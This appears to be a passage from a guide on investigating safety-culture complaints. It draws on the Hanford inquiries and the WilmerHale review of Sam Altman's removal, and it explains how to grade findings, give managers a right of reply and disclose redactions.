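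The Board also found that managers had not passed on to two senior officials a 2009 study of how quickly radioactive particles settle out of the air. The study put the speed at 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres per second, but the project went on using 1.0, a less cautious figure for calculating the public's exposure. These events are good evidence that managers discouraged dissent in specific cases. But investigators chose the 45 witnesses because of an allegation, so their testimony can't show how common the problem was.

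The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) noted in an August letter that the Department of Energy had accepted its recommendation but not its findings. In KNKX's *Hanford safety board reacts to Energy Secretary Chu's letter* (2011), the Board's chairman, Peter Winokur, said the Board believed the safety culture had "failed", while the department believed it was "good" but needed improvement. The department had asked for the Board's transcripts, interview notes and exhibits, according to a Department of Energy letter (2011). The Board's record was not public, which protected its witnesses but left readers unable to check how the Board had weighed their accounts.

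The department's second review better measured how common the reluctance was. According to the Hanford Advisory Board's *Final Meeting Summary* (2012), the reviewers said that each focus group had five to ten people and no managers, so that staff could speak without fear for their jobs. In total, the groups included between 185 and 370 people. Behavioural scientists trained the interviewers, and 140 of 190 people returned a survey. Staff of the department's local office did not fear retaliation but doubted that managers would act on concerns. At Bechtel, fear was most common among construction workers.

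The Department of Energy (2012) accepted these findings. Since the same oversight office carried out both reviews, its lack of independence can't by itself explain why the second was more critical. Better methods probably account for much of the change, but the culture may also have got worse. One reviewer thought turnover among senior managers partly explained the results for the local office, and news of what happened to Tamosaitis had more than a year to spread.

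A fourth group disagreed with the Board while the department's second review was still under way. Pfaff (2012), in *Safety Culture*, quotes the November 2011 report of the Independent Safety and Quality Culture Assessment Team (2011) as finding "no widespread evidence of a chilled atmosphere adverse to safety". The phrase could mean that the team found little evidence anywhere, or that it found strong evidence in a few places. Only the first reading clearly conflicts with the idea that some groups were afraid.

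Some of the conflict came from undefined terms. The 2012 reviewers left out the term "chilled work environment" because it had no clear definition, although one of them said their report basically described one. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later criticised the department for not clearly defining what counts as evidence of such an environment. Without a definition, investigators can agree about what staff said and still disagree about whether the workplace was chilled.

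The evidence as a whole supports the findings that managers discouraged dissent in particular cases and that staff in many groups were reluctant to raise concerns. It does not establish that Tamosaitis lost his post in retaliation, because none of the three inquiries set out to decide that.

The department repeated its 2011 method in 2014 and 2015, which makes the later results easier to compare. By 2015 Bechtel staff gave more positive answers on all 12 survey measures, and ten of these improvements were statistically significant, according to the Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2015). Some construction workers still thought that raising concerns affected layoffs and promotions. The Board closed its recommendation in 2019.

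### WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal

The Hanford inquiries at least published their reasoning. OpenAI published only a summary of the review by the law firm WilmerHale into why the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. WilmerHale reported to two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

The firm's dozens of interviews and 30,000 documents show how much evidence the lawyers gathered, not how they resolved conflicts between witnesses. In the March 2024 summary, OpenAI gave these main findings:

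- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his removal.
- The board had the authority to remove him, but his conduct did not require it.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

The summary names no witness, quotes no document and doesn't say what standard of proof the firm used.

Mira Murati later gave sworn evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misinformed her about a safety review. Her testimony does not contradict the finding about trust and, if anything, helps explain why trust broke down. It also does not contradict the finding about whether his conduct required dismissal, since that is a judgement on which reasonable directors could differ.

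Murati's testimony is harder to reconcile with the third finding, but it doesn't disprove it. She was not a director, so she could speak about what Altman told her but not about why the board voted as it did. A director might also object to a false statement about a safety review because it was false, without thinking the model was dangerous. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

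However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that was one reason she stopped trusting him, the summary separates trust from safety too sharply.

Some of the accounts also draw on the same source. Ilya Sutskever, another director who voted for the removal, testified in a 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Where the memo relies on her, it is not a second source for what she says. Toner's discovery about the joint safety committee's approvals is better corroboration, because it concerns a different event and she seems to have learned of it another way.

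Altman disputes the testimony against him, and Murati has since founded a competing AI company. These are reasons to treat the testimony with care, but not to dismiss sworn evidence. The summary's statement that safety was not a cause remains unverified, though it may still be true. The most useful evidence for checking it would be notes from interviews with the directors who voted, and their messages from November 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale heard Murati's account and gave it little weight, or never heard it.

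### Four grades of finding

Investigators should word a finding so that readers know how far the evidence goes. Each example sentence below is worded for different evidence about the invented launch in which training overran, testers lost 12 working days and a second round of biological-weapons tests was missing.

| Grade | When to use it | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | The evidence for the whole claim meets the standard | "We find it more likely than not that the head of product refused the testers' request for 12 more days, knowing that they would have to drop planned tests." |
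| Partly substantiated | Some parts meet the standard and others don't | "We find that the testers dropped the second round for lack of time. The evidence does not establish that the head of product knew about that round." |
| Not substantiated | The evidence doesn't meet the standard, but the claim could still be true | "Two employees said that a vice-president told them to stop looking for problems. We found no record of this and could not interview him, so we can neither confirm it nor rule it out." |
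| Refuted | Good evidence shows that the claim is false | "The test log shows that the second round ran on the release version under another name. The claim that managers cancelled it is wrong." |

An inquiry that uses the balance of probabilities needs a stricter rule for finding a claim refuted. A claim that is 45% likely is more likely false than true, but the evidence has not refuted it. A sensible rule is to require clear and convincing evidence that the claim is false.

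A finding usually needs separate sentences for the act and the motive. If the evidence on motive is weak, it is safer to write "the head of product kept the launch date after learning that tests would be missed" than "the head of product put profit ahead of safety". The first wording is probably also more damaging to a company that wants to deny the finding.

Investigators should avoid vague phrases such as "no evidence of pressure," which could follow a search of every launch channel or a single conversation with a vice-president. They should state where they looked.

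### The right of reply

Before publication, the investigator sends the draft findings to the company and the relevant passages to each manager they criticise. The British call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who complained in court that government inspectors had condemned him without a fair chance to answer. A manager needs enough detail to respond, such as the launch, the decision and the date, but not the names of witnesses. Before sending the passages, the investigator rereads them as the manager would, looking for anything that only one employee could have known.

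The investigator should weigh the company's reply like any other evidence. A statement that the company takes safety seriously has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since any company would say so. But suppose the company produces a note from before the launch in which the lead tester says she dropped the test because it was useless. If the note is genuine and has a ratio of 0.1, it lowers the earlier result from 92% to 52% if the accounts are independent, and from 78% to 26% if they are not. The second figure is well below the balance of probabilities. The investigator should check the note's history and ask the tester about it privately before changing the finding.

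The investigator publishes the reply, or a fair summary of it, next to the finding it disputes. The investigator also lists any substantive changes made after reading the reply, so readers can see whether a detail such as a date was corrected or a conclusion was softened.

### Disclosing limits and redactions

Readers can judge a finding only if they know what the investigator was unable to see. The report should disclose:

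- the standard of proof for each kind of finding, and the date on which the inquiry chose it;
- how many people the investigator invited and interviewed in each office, who selected them, and whether anyone from the company attended;
- which records the company refused, had deleted or supplied only as summaries;
- who paid for the inquiry, and any other ties between the investigator and the company;
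- what new evidence would change each main finding.

Stating a limit alongside the finding it affects is more useful than giving a general warning such as "our access was limited." For example, a report might say, "We saw the launch emails but not the managers' private messages, so we may have missed an order to drop the test."

For each redaction, the report should give the reason, the length and whether the missing text affects the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI can both require some cuts to their evaluators' reports, so an inquiry at either lab should expect to publish an incomplete text. Three blacked-out lines might hide a customer's name or the only evidence in a manager's favour. A suitable note would be: "The company removed 40 words describing a security system. They do not bear on who cancelled the test."

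If the removed text matters and the company won't restore it, the investigator should either weaken the finding until the published evidence supports it, or keep the finding and state that part of its basis is missing, with confirmation from an independent person who has read the full version. If the contract forbids even mentioning the cut, the investigator should withhold the finding and say that the terms prevented a fair account of it.
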